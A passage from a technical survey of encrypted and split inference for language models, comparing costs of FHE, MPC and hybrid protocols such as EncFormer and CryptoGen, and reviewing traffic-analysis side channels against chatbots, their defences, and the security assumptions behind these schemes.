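Earlier papers on function secret sharing usually reported only the online phase and assumed that enough keys were already in place. The differences between the table's rows imply that Sigma transfers about 18.5 gigabytes to process one text with BERT-base, only about 1 gigabyte of it in the online phase. Nearly all the rest is keys, each of which can be used only once.

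A service can send keys overnight, but it has to store them and can run out. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, 200 jobs of 128 small pictures each needed about 3.8 terabytes of keys. When the store was too small, jobs waited more than 300 seconds for new keys. On the slowest link, running out cut Orca's throughput on ResNet-20 from about six pictures a second to 0.4. Reading the keys for BERT-base from a slow disk, at 1 gigabyte per second, made the online phase 47% longer on the middle long-distance link.

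CrypTen's offline phase is much lighter and adds only 11 seconds even on the slowest link. Its weakness is the number of round trips it needs, but queries sent in a batch can share them. On the fastest long-distance link, batches of 128 texts raised its throughput on BERT-base 51-fold. Batching would suit a hospital with a day's records to process, but a single phone user rarely has 128 queries to send at once.

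The offline phase costs money even when no one is waiting for it. Huang and colleagues used Amazon's prices of about 0.1 cents per second for a machine with one GPU and 2 cents per gigabyte on its fastest links. At those rates, 149 seconds of FHE costs about 15 cents, while Sigma's traffic for one text costs about 37 cents. CrypTen was often cheaper than Sigma and sometimes cheaper than FHE.

The ranking is different for energy use. FHE used the most in nearly every setting because it keeps the GPU busy throughout, at about 250 watts. CrypTen used the least, although with the small models up to half of its energy went to processors that were waiting for messages. The energy figures are also estimates, made by multiplying typical power draws by running times.

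### EncFormer, a measured hybrid

Zhu and colleagues did measure a hybrid protocol, their own EncFormer. Much of their work went into conversions.

EncFormer stores values in the imaginary parts of CKKS ciphertexts as well as the real parts, which halves the traffic for converting two lists of values in both directions, from 20.97 to 10.49 megabytes.

The server can cut traffic further, to 6.41 megabytes, by shrinking the ciphertext's modulus before sending it, because a ciphertext that the device is about to decrypt needs no spare levels. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer time falls from 1.69 seconds to 0.51.

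EncFormer also has a rule for deciding where to convert. Extra conversion is worthwhile if it saves more computing and MPC time than it adds:

(change in conversion time) + (change in HE and MPC time) < 0

The rule applies mainly to GELU, which needs a polynomial in the middle of its range. The parties can convert only the input and compute the polynomial under MPC. Or the server can compute two versions of the polynomial under HE, one for negative and one for positive inputs, and the parties convert both along with the input. MPC then only has to select the right value. For BERT-base, the second option sends 24 more ciphertexts per block. At 400 megabits per second, it adds 0.50 seconds of conversion per block and saves 0.39, so it is slower overall. At 100 megabits per second with an 80-millisecond round trip, it adds 2.01 seconds and saves 2.31. By this estimate, the second option saves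 less than four seconds over all 12 blocks on the slower network, in a run of almost nine minutes.

The tests used one A100, with three timed runs per measurement. The network times are again calculated from counts of messages and bytes. GPT-2 processed 64 tokens and the two BERT models 128. The table gives the total time in minutes, with the online MPC traffic in the last column.

| Model and system | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms | Online MPC traffic |
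|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: BOLT | 7.6 | 12.4 | 31.8 | 51.6 | 34.8 GB |
| GPT-2: BumbleBee | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 2.5 GB |
| GPT-2: BLB | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 GB |
| GPT-2: EncFormer | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 1.0 GB |
| BERT-base: BOLT | 15.5 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 122.7 | 63.6 GB |
| BERT-base: BumbleBee | 4.3 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 5.8 GB |
| BERT-base: BLB | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 3.0 GB |
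| BERT-base: EncFormer | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 GB |
| BERT-large: BOLT | 43.8 | 49.3 | 208.2 | 260.6 | 158.9 GB |
| BERT-large: BumbleBee | 9.7 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 49.2 | 15.2 GB |
| BERT-large: BLB | 6.6 | 9.8 | 16.2 | 24.9 | 7.8 GB |
| BERT-large: EncFormer | 5.3 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 5.8 GB |

Zhu and colleagues copied the figures for the other three systems from those systems' papers, which used different hardware and software. The large gap between BOLT and the others is probably real, since BOLT sends more than ten times as much data. EncFormer's average lead of 1.3 times over BLB is small enough that differences in hardware could explain it.

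EncFormer also simplifies the model more than BOLT does. It replaces softmax with a formula that adds a constant to each score, raises the result to the fifth power and divides by another constant, so the parties don't need to compute exponentials or divide by a secret value. Its layer normalization uses a fixed scale, which removes the square root and lets each side work on its own shares. The model's owner has to retrain the model for each task to use these changes. Accuracy on three standard language tests was 0.65, 0.99 and 2.53 percentage points lower than with an ordinary BERT-base.

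The last two networks in the table differ only in round-trip time, so the difference in running time can be used to estimate how many round trips EncFormer makes. With BERT-base, an extra 76 milliseconds per trip adds 4.3 minutes, which implies about 3,400 round trips. Zhu and colleagues count only seven MPC rounds per block, or 84 in all. They evidently count each comparison operation as one round, although it takes many messages.

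EncFormer's traffic figures also look too low. The table leaves out the ciphertexts sent for conversion, which an appendix lists as only 0.21 gigabytes for BERT-base, assuming 256 kilobytes each. But in the GELU calculation, 24 ciphertexts take 2.01 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, which implies about 1 megabyte each. At that size, the 864 ciphertexts converted in a full run total 0.9 gigabytes. The reported times are supposed to include conversion, but the difference between the 1-gigabit and 100-megabit columns accounts for only about 2.1 gigabytes of traffic in total. On a slow connection, the true times may be a minute or more longer.

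These results cast doubt on the expectation that hybrids fall between FHE and MPC. On the slowest link that Huang and colleagues considered, EncFormer would take a little over six minutes, calculated by adding the time for its 3,400 round trips and 2.2 gigabytes of data to roughly 107 seconds of computing. On the same link, CrypTen took four minutes, Sigma five and FHE an estimated two and a half. The comparison is rough because the GPUs and software differ and because Sigma, unlike EncFormer, needs a dealer to prepare its keys. Still, a hybrid can require both the heavy computing of HE and the many messages of MPC.

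### Why faster GPUs favor HE

A ciphertext consists of polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, and an HE operation repeats the same arithmetic on all of them, which GPUs are built to do. In the latency sum, a faster GPU reduces C, which is nearly all of FHE's running time, but not the network terms R·t and D/B. On the fastest long-distance link, CrypTen spent about 177 of its 182 seconds on BERT-base waiting for the network, so even an infinitely fast GPU would save only about 3%.

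Huang and colleagues expect this difference to matter more over time, because processors have improved much faster than long-distance round-trip times, which are limited by signal speed. But in their projections, FHE still has difficulty matching the online phase of function secret sharing, even if computing improves 100 times more than communication. FHE gains most when the comparison also includes the offline phase.

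GPU speed also affects the main evidence that hybrids beat FHE. Zhu and colleagues ran EncFormer and two FHE-only systems, THOR and Powerformer, on the HE library Liberate.FHE. For BERT-base, EncFormer took 180 seconds on the fastest network and 218 on the slowest, against 344 for Powerformer and 623 for THOR. Bootstrapping alone accounted for 104 seconds of Powerformer's time and 338 of THOR's. (The paper describes these as times for BERT-base in one place and as times per block in another, so the ratios are safer than the absolute figures.)

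PhantomFHE, the library behind EncFormer's main results, is on average about ten times as fast as Liberate.FHE, but it can't bootstrap, so the FHE-only systems could not use it. If all HE work in the comparison ran ten times faster, Powerformer would take about 34 seconds. EncFormer would take 24 seconds on the fastest network but 63 on the slowest, because its nonlinear steps would still take 46 seconds there. These estimates are only arithmetic on published figures, but they suggest that EncFormer's lead on a slow connection depends on Liberate.FHE being slow.

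### Why memory runs out

Homomorphic encryption increases the size of both activations and weights. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the activations for 1,024 tokens grow from about 2 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes. The server doesn't encrypt the weights, but it must encode them in the ciphertext's format before multiplying them by a ciphertext, which makes a 16-bit weight about 110 times as long. It also repeats weights to match the way tokens are packed. Storing the encoded weights in advance, instead of encoding them for each query, cut the time for one linear layer from 354 seconds to 270.

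BERT-base normally takes about 220 megabytes at two bytes per weight, but Gong and colleagues put its encoded weights at more than 700 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. They give two figures for the encrypted activations, 110 gigabytes in the introduction and 53 gigabytes in a later breakdown. Both exceed the 40 gigabytes of memory on each of their A100s.

GPU memory also limits the shorter tests. Huang and colleagues estimated that under FHE, the largest layer of BERT-base needs 112 gigabytes of GPU memory for 128 tokens, and the largest layer of ResNet-50 needs 228 gigabytes. Moving data between the GPU and the computer's main memory could make that BERT-base layer 30 times slower. CrypTen, which uses secure multi-party computation, needed 4 gigabytes for BERT-base and 2 for ResNet-50.

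Adding GPUs can slow HE computations. HE libraries store each large coefficient as remainders modulo many smaller primes. If each GPU handles only some of the primes, the remainders must be brought together every time a ciphertext's slots are rotated, and a transformer needs tens of thousands of rotations for a long text. In one test, an encrypted matrix multiplication took 16.7 seconds on one A6000, 37.5 on two and 62.3 on four.

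Gong and colleagues' AEGIS system keeps data that will soon be needed together on the same GPU and sends other data while the GPUs are computing. It ran 1.86 times as fast on two GPUs as on one, and up to 3.86 times as fast on four. On four A100s, it ran BERT-base in 193 seconds for 128 tokens, 544 seconds for 512 tokens and 5,036 seconds (84 minutes) for 2,048 tokens.

On a single A6000, the same model took 1,617 seconds for 128 tokens, about 11 times Huang and colleagues' estimate for that card. AEGIS builds on Liberate.FHE, which probably explains much of the difference. Absolute FHE times therefore depend heavily on the software.

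Hybrids need less memory because they avoid bootstrapping. AEGIS starts with 35 levels so that it can bootstrap, while EncFormer's HE stages need between 4 and 10. Fewer levels make both the ciphertexts and the encoded weights smaller, which is how EncFormer could run on one GPU. EncFormer's texts were short, though, and the number of attention scores grows with the square of text length under any protocol.

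### Generating text

Most of the results so far are for running the model once on a text, which is enough to classify a medical note or rate a review. A chatbot has to run the model again for every token of its reply.

Ordinary language models avoid much of the repeated work by storing the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, so they compute a query, key and value only for each new token. Hybrid protocols such as BOLT have no encrypted version of this store, so they process the whole text again for every new token. They also pack the same feature from many tokens into each ciphertext, which leaves most of its slots empty when there is only one token.

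*CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid protocol that stores encrypted keys and values. It packs the prompt across tokens, as BOLT does, then switches to packing all the features of one token together. With a 128-token prompt, the switch reduces multiplications per new token from 768 to 64 in one part of the attention step.

They tested GPT-2 on a 16-core processor without a GPU and compared it with a version of BOLT they had adapted to generate text. The table gives the measured time for one block and the time for one new token, calculated by multiplying the block time by GPT-2's 12 blocks.

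| Length of text | BOLT, one block | BOLT, one token | CryptoGen, one block | CryptoGen, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.9 s | 2.4 min | 9.6 s | 1.9 min |
| 128 tokens | 28.4 s | 5.7 min | 16.5 s | 3.3 min |
| 256 tokens | 81.1 s | 16.2 min | 33.8 s | 6.8 min |
| 512 tokens | 225.7 s | 45.1 min | 65.6 s | 13.1 min |

CryptoGen's linear layers take about the same time at every length, but attention takes longer as the length grows because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. At 512 tokens, attention takes 57 of the 66 seconds. These figures give a speedup of 1.7 to 3.4 times over BOLT between 128 and 512 tokens, well below the 4.4 to 7.6 times that Zhang and colleagues report in their summary.

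At 3.3 minutes per token, a 100-token reply would take five and a half hours. Cunningham's unencrypted split inference produced more than eight tokens a second with a far larger model.

A GPU would shorten the computing, but the round trips would remain. EncFormer's times for GPT-2 imply about 2,200 round trips for one pass through the model. Processing one token instead of 64 makes the messages smaller but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of round trips, because the steps still have to follow one another. If the number stayed the same, the round trips alone would take almost three minutes per new token, at 80 milliseconds each.

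### What the device has to do

In a hybrid protocol, the device takes part in every conversion and every MPC step, as well as encrypting the question and decrypting the answer. When EncFormer runs BERT-base, the device decrypts 576 ciphertexts and encrypts 288 per text for the conversions alone. In CryptoGen, the device also decrypts and re-encrypts stored ciphertexts that have nearly used up their room for error, after the server masks them. This added less than 1% to the running time for texts of up to 512 tokens.

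None of these tests used a phone. Zhu and colleagues measured the local MPC computation on an A100 GPU, and Zhang and colleagues ran everything on a workstation with 125 gigabytes of memory. Computation on a weak device would take longer than the published times, but on a poor connection the device would still spend most of its time waiting for the network.

The traffic may be a bigger problem. A query on a 128-token text transfers more than 2 gigabytes, so ten queries a day would use over 600 gigabytes a month. Function secret sharing would also need space for keys. With Sigma, BERT-base used 18.9 gigabytes of main memory, more than most phones have, and storing keys for ten queries in advance would take about ten times as much space.

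With FHE, the device does much less during a query, but the evaluation keys are large. Gong and colleagues counted 20.45 gigabytes of keys per user at 128 tokens. At 100 megabits per second, uploading them would take about 27 minutes. The device uploads each set of keys only once, but the server has to store a separate set for every user and load the right one into its GPUs for each query.

### How far the tested models are from current ones

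BERT-base has 110 million weights, and the tested version of GPT-2 is about the same size. BERT-large, the biggest model in EncFormer's tests, has roughly 300 million weights in its transformer blocks. Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards, is more than 60 times the size of BERT-base, and the largest openly published models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

The linear work grows roughly with the number of weights, while the traffic for nonlinear steps depends on the number of blocks and the number of values in each. Mistral 7B has 32 blocks with 4,096 values per token, compared with 12 blocks and 768 values in BERT-base, or about 14 times as many in total. If EncFormer's traffic grew in proportion, processing 128 tokens with a model of Mistral 7B's shape would transfer about 31 gigabytes. Round trips would rise with the number of blocks, from 3,400 to about 9,000, and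 would take 12 minutes at 80 milliseconds each.

Prompts have also grown, and one that includes a long document or a conversation's history can run to many thousands of tokens. Most of these tests used prompts of at most 128 tokens, and none used more than 2,048.

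## What can someone watching the network learn from encrypted traffic?

A hybrid protocol exchanges gigabytes of data over networks that neither the user nor the cloud company controls. Someone at an internet provider or on the same Wi-Fi can record this traffic and try to break the encryption to read it. They can also study the size, number and timing of the messages without decrypting them, which is called traffic analysis. Broken encryption mainly threatens plain split inference, but traffic analysis works to some degree against every arrangement.

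### What the encrypted connection contains

Most online services encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). A connection starts with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity with a certificate and the two machines use public-key cryptography, such as RSA or elliptic curves, to agree on a secret key. They then encrypt everything else with that key and a faster cipher such as AES. The system in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* sends its activations through a Secure Shell (SSH) tunnel, which works similarly.

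An eavesdropper who records a whole connection, including the handshake, can work out the secret key and decrypt the recording if someone later finds a way to break the public-key step. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the US National Security Agency (NSA) as warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available".

With plain split inference, an eavesdropper who records the traffic and decrypts it gets readable activations. Like the server, they can then recover nearly all of a text if they have the weights of the device's layers. They can also keep the recording until better reconstruction attacks are available, and the user cannot delete it.

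In a hybrid protocol, the TLS connection carries HE ciphertexts and masked numbers. The server already sees all these messages, so an eavesdropper who breaks TLS sees nothing that the server doesn't. A protocol that hides the query from the server therefore also hides it from the eavesdropper, as long as its own cryptography is secure. The protocol still needs TLS to stop an outsider from impersonating the server or altering messages. Biswas and colleagues, for example, assume that SAFHIRE's traffic is authenticated and encrypted.

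Designs that split a query between two servers depend more on TLS. In the earlier example, the secret 7 was split into the shares 62 and 45. If the phone sends one share to each server, an eavesdropper on its Wi-Fi can record both connections. If TLS fails, the eavesdropper can add the shares to recover the secret, even if the servers' operators have never colluded. Fission has a similar weakness if its servers communicate over public networks, because someone who decrypted all the links would have every shuffled value.

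### The warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching software won't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a set of newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. They also say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind HE.

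The statement doesn't specify the affected algorithms or how much computing an attack would take. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The US government has revealed little more. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). In its guidance, it tells operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some that many websites use. But as Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA doesn't say that anyone has broken those methods, and it suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. NIST (2026), which sets the post-quantum standards, says it remains confident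 in them.

All these bodies recommend moving faster to post-quantum cryptography. Its standards replace the methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages, so the weaknesses are probably in those methods rather than in ciphers like AES. If so, the weaknesses affect the part of TLS that protects recorded traffic.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. US government agencies have until 2035 to finish. Neither change protects traffic that someone has already recorded. A person who sends medical questions through plain split inference over an older kind of connection relies on that connection's cryptography for as long as the questions remain sensitive.

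### What one pass through a model gives away

TLS hides what a message says but not how long it is. With the ciphers most services use, the encrypted message is longer than the original by a constant C:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

In a hybrid protocol, encrypted traffic reveals little about the content of a query. A secret share of 7 takes up as much space as a share of −7, and an HE ciphertext has the same size whatever numbers it holds. The parties also compute a result for every range of a function like GELU, whichever range the input falls in. The number and size of the messages therefore depend on the model and the size of the input, not on the values in it.

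SAFHIRE uses one round of messages for each linear layer, so an eavesdropper can count the rounds to learn how many such layers the network has. The eavesdropper can also see the messages shrink as the activations do. This may be enough to recognize a well-known architecture. But 32-by-32-pixel pictures of a cat and a truck produce messages of the same number and size. Biswas and colleagues list the number and size of messages as leakage they accept, along with the facts about the model that the server gives the device during setup. They exclude other side channels, such as timing, from their threat model.

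An FHE-only system exchanges only a query and an answer, so it reveals even less to an eavesdropper, who can see only how much data is sent and how long the answer takes.

Text is more revealing than pictures of a fixed size because its length varies. In Cunningham's split-inference system, the device would send about 295 kilobytes to the cloud for an average general question from AlpacaEval and about 918 kilobytes for an average medical entry from iCliniq. An eavesdropper can infer little about the subject from length alone, but length can help them check a suspicion that the user is sending a particular document.

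The device can hide the length by padding every text to the same number of tokens, but this makes encrypted inference much slower. Padding a 128-token text to 512 tokens would nearly triple the wait, based on Gong and colleagues' FHE times for BERT-base.

### What changes when the model writes a reply

A chatbot runs its model once per token, and each run can take minutes under encryption. An eavesdropper could therefore count the runs without precise measurements and learn the length of the reply.

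The length of a model's output can reveal sensitive information. In *Time Will Tell* (2024), Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found that the number of output tokens can depend on the language a model is translating into, or on the category it assigns to a text. Longer outputs take longer to generate, so the total response time was enough to infer the language or category.

Encryption alone doesn't hide the length of a reply. A server that generates encrypted tokens can't recognize the one that marks the end of the reply. It must either generate a fixed number of tokens, which wastes time, or wait for the device to send a stop signal, which reveals the length.

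Models that skip some computation depending on the input can reveal more. Some stop at an early layer when their confidence in the answer is high enough. A hybrid protocol for BERT-base uses MPC 48 times in a full run but would use it only 24 times if the model stopped halfway, so anyone counting messages could tell easy inputs from hard ones. Other models drop tokens that seem unimportant as they run, which would make later messages smaller by an amount that depends on the text.

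Speculative decoding, the family of methods that includes lookahead decoding, is another such shortcut. It sends several tokens together when its guesses about the next tokens are right, and only one when they are wrong. Predictable passages therefore produce different traffic patterns from surprising ones, even when the text is encrypted.

### How much ordinary chatbot traffic reveals

The clearest measurements come from ordinary chatbots, whose servers read the user's text and stream the reply over TLS. These measurements show which kinds of traffic pattern are informative, but the attacks' success rates don't apply directly to hybrid protocols.

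In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* that the size of each encrypted message revealed the length of the token inside it. They trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into plausible sentences, and it reconstructed around 27% of the responses. Also in 2024, Carlini and Nasr used the timing of messages to infer properties of a conversation in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*. Their method works because techniques like speculative decoding generate some tokens faster than others.

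Split inference can hide token lengths if the last layers run on the device. The cloud then returns an activation of 8,192 bytes for each token, whether the word is "a" or "appendicitis". In Fan and Wang's design, the server picks the words, so token lengths still leak if it streams the words one at a time.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a conversation's subject rather than its exact words. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

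The main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Perfect detection scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Sizes were usually more useful than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64.3%.

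Scores also varied by hosting service. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.6% when OpenAI hosted it and 93.4% when Microsoft did. Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest score, 71.2%.

Finding a rare conversation in a large volume of traffic is much harder. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. They reported that, for 17 models, the classifier could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. At this ratio, a classifier that finds 20% of the targets can raise only one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated conversations for half of its alarms to be right. The experiment used 11,716 unrelated questions, which is too few to establish such a low rate. The published figures suggest that each test set contained only about 2,340 of them. A single false alarm in a set that size would cut the projected precision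 to 10.5%, even if the classifier found half of the targets.

McDonald and Bar Or say these projections should be interpreted cautiously, but they consider their results a lower bound on what an attacker could do. More training data improved the attack, and someone who watched the same user over many conversations could combine the evidence. But many of their 100 questions are rewordings of "Is money laundering illegal?", which probably produce similar answers. A broader subject, such as a person's health, might be harder to recognize. The experiment shows convincingly that encrypted replies carry information about the topic, but it's still unclear whether an internet provider could search millions of conversations without getting too many false alarms.

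### Speculative decoding

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) studies a more limited problem. The attacker knows that a patient has asked a medical chatbot one of 50 questions and tries to identify which one. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Beforehand, the attacker asks the chatbot each question up to 30 times, records the message sizes, and trains a classifier on them.

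The table gives the share of questions identified in tests of four kinds of speculative decoding at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies.

| Method | Source of the guesses | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller language model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| Lookahead | Word sequences from the model's own earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
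| EAGLE | The model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The attack also worked when all 50 questions began with "What are the symptoms of", so it didn't rely on the form of the question. It was less successful when the patient worded the questions differently from the attacker; the three methods' best results then ranged from 18.8% to 40%. When the attacker trained only on a separate list of common diseases, the classifier named a disease with similar symptoms 23 to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guesses from the same list.

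EAGLE's result comes from a rented server more than 1,500 miles from the user. On that connection, a classifier that used timing instead of sizes identified only 14.4% of the questions, and simulated heavy load on the server reduced this to 6.4%. Message sizes are more reliable than timing because they don't change when a server is busy.

These accuracies apply only when the user's question is on the attacker's list. A real chatbot also receives many unlisted questions, and the study didn't measure how often the classifier would mistake one of them for a listed question.

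Cunningham's split-inference system also uses lookahead decoding. The words of the reply never cross the network, but each message contains activations for all the positions the cloud has to check, plus a mask specifying which earlier tokens each position may use. The mask grows with the text. Message sizes can therefore still vary with what the model is writing. Wei and colleagues tested streams of readable text inside TLS, so their percentages don't measure how well an attack on this system would work.

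### What it costs to hide the pattern

A service can disguise its traffic by adding meaningless bytes to messages (padding), sending several tokens together (batching), or inserting dummy messages. The table shows how well these defenses worked on ordinary chatbots. The first three rows use McDonald and Bar Or's detection score, where guessing gives about 50%. The remaining rows show the share of questions that Wei and colleagues identified at a temperature of 0.8, where guessing gives 2%.

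| Defense | Tested on | Without defense | With defense | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o-mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Five tokens per message | GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Dummy messages | GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | REST | 100% | 27% | 5 to 8.7 times the payload |
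| One message per 20 decoding steps | REST | 100% | 52% | 20 times the wait between updates |
| One message per 20 decoding steps | Lookahead | 65% | 9.2% | 20 times the wait between updates |
| Padding every message to 1,024 bytes | All but EAGLE | Up to 100% | 2% | 230 times the payload |

These defenses worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o-mini. McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. But they simulated the batching by merging messages they had already recorded, and some services that actually sent tokens in batches were still vulnerable. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the attack on it still scored 83.5%.

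Hiding the length of each token isn't enough either. Wei and colleagues padded all tokens to the same size, and their attack still identified more than half of the questions because the number of tokens per message varied.

Padding to a constant size was the only defense that reduced the attack to guessing. It increases the amount of text data by a factor of 230, but the text in a message averages only four or five bytes. A reply sent in 500 messages would therefore grow from about 2 kilobytes to half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. These figures leave out the other data in each message, so total traffic would grow by a smaller factor. Constant padding doesn't hide the number or timing of messages.

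After McDonald and Bar Or warned 28 providers in June 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defenses between August and October. Other providers declined to make changes or didn't respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now pad each part of a streamed reply with a random amount of text. McDonald and Bar Or think this padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, although their test shows only a small drop in the detection score. All the attack results on undefended services date from before these defenses were introduced.

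Hybrid protocols have less need for this kind of padding. If every new token takes the same number of messages, and the message sizes depend only on the length of the text so far, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the words from the sizes. The eavesdropper can still see the length of the reply and any variation in timing.

But a chatbot company needs to hide the pattern only from outsiders, since its server already reads the conversation. In a hybrid protocol, the server also shouldn't learn about the query, yet it can count how many times it runs the model. Dummy messages can hide a reply's length from an eavesdropper, but hiding it from the server requires running the model for extra tokens. At CryptoGen's speed of 3.3 minutes per token, padding a 20-token reply to 100 tokens would add almost four and a half hours.

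## What do the security guarantees assume, and how firm are the assumptions?

Zhu and colleagues prove their hybrid protocol secure under the assumptions that the device and server both follow the protocol and that nobody can break CKKS. The proof shows that nothing leaks beyond the answer, but it doesn't limit what the answer itself reveals. Designs with several servers also depend on the operators keeping their data separate. Most of these assumptions have already failed in at least one case, and the fixes usually add computation time, increase network traffic or reduce accuracy.

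### Parties that cheat

The semi-honest assumption is weakest for users, because anyone can install an app and modify it, while a cloud company has auditors and a reputation to protect. In the earlier ReLU example, the device held 40 and the server held 50, which are shares of 26 when numbers wrap around at 64. If a cheating device enters 45 instead, the two parties compute on 31. The server can't detect the change, because 45 is as plausible a share as 40.

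*Muse* (2021), by Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, some of whom also developed Delphi, shows how a client can exploit this freedom. The client alters its shares to control what the nonlinear steps do, which makes the layers' weights much easier to work out. This attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers, so the cryptography made the model easier to steal than an ordinary online service would have.

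The usual defense attaches a secret tag to every shared value. Suppose numbers wrap around at the prime 101 and the server chooses a secret key, 7. The parties hold shares of the value 26 and shares of its tag, 7 × 26 = 182, which wraps to 81. If the device adds 5 to its share of the value, it must also add 7 × 5 = 35 to its share of the tag to match. It doesn't know the key, so it has only one chance in 101 of guessing the right amount. Real systems use a much larger modulus, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible.

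Muse used tags of this kind. Its online phase was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of a similar semi-honest protocol, and much of the extra work went into the offline phase. A year later, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues presented SIMC, which had a more efficient way of protecting ReLU. SIMC sent 23 to 29 times less data than Muse and ran up to 11.4 times as fast. Both systems were built for image classifiers, and their security guarantees still depend on the server following the protocol.

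A cheating server doesn't receive the answer, so it has to attack more indirectly. It could tamper with a computation so that the result is wrong only for certain inputs, then watch whether the device complains or tries again. It could also save money by running a worse model than the one the user is paying for, and the user would have trouble telling because they never see the weights. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the client mix its own pictures with public ones whose correct answers it already knows. The server can't tell which are which, so it risks getting caught whenever it cheats. On ResNet-50, Fusion ran 1.18 times as fast as a semi-honest protocol and sent 2.64 times less data.

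The method suits a client with a batch of pictures better than someone asking a chatbot a single question, which may have no one correct reply to check. Protection against cheating hasn't become standard for language models, and Zhu and colleagues don't include it.

### Servers that combine their data

When several servers hold the shares, privacy depends on the operators' conduct outside the protocol. SECO stays private if two of its three operators collude, and privateMDI tolerates a chosen number of colluding operators in each cluster, but every such design has a limit beyond which operators can combine their shares to recover the data. Tags can't detect this collusion, because operators can follow every step correctly and compare their records afterwards, even years later if they kept them, without changing any message in the protocol.

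The protection therefore depends on who runs the servers. If one company runs them all, the arrangement still protects against an intruder or employee with access to only one server, but it offers little more than a promise not to look as protection against the company itself. Two separate companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider have a similar problem, because the provider may be able to inspect both. The two companies may also run the same software, in which case a single flaw or malicious update could expose every share.

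Legal independence is harder to get than separate ownership. A court or security agency with authority over both operators could order them to hand over their shares, possibly in secret. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google's exposure-notification system split phones' statistics between a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, and the US National Institutes of Health. These are very different kinds of institution, but both are subject to US law.

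Putting the operators in different countries would weaken that objection but lengthen every round trip between them. A two-party protocol avoids the question of collusion because the user's own device holds one of the shares.

### Decrypted results that leave the device

CKKS has a weakness that ordinary encryption doesn't. Decrypting a CKKS ciphertext (a, b) gives m + e, the message plus a small error, and the scheme treats that error as part of an approximate answer. In 2021, Li and Micciancio pointed out what happens if someone else sees this result. The formula for decryption rearranges to

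a·s = (m + e) − b (mod Q)

The server already has a and b, so once it also has the exact value of m + e, the only unknown left is the secret key s. The error no longer protects the key, because the decrypted result includes it.

CKKS had a correct security proof under the standard definition, in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them (the challenge) and tries to tell which it is, without ever seeing anything decrypted. A stronger definition for ordinary encryption lets the attacker request decryptions of anything except the challenge, but no homomorphic scheme can meet it. Pelissier explains why in *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE*. The attacker can add the challenge to itself, ask for the decryption of the sum and halve the result to recover the message.

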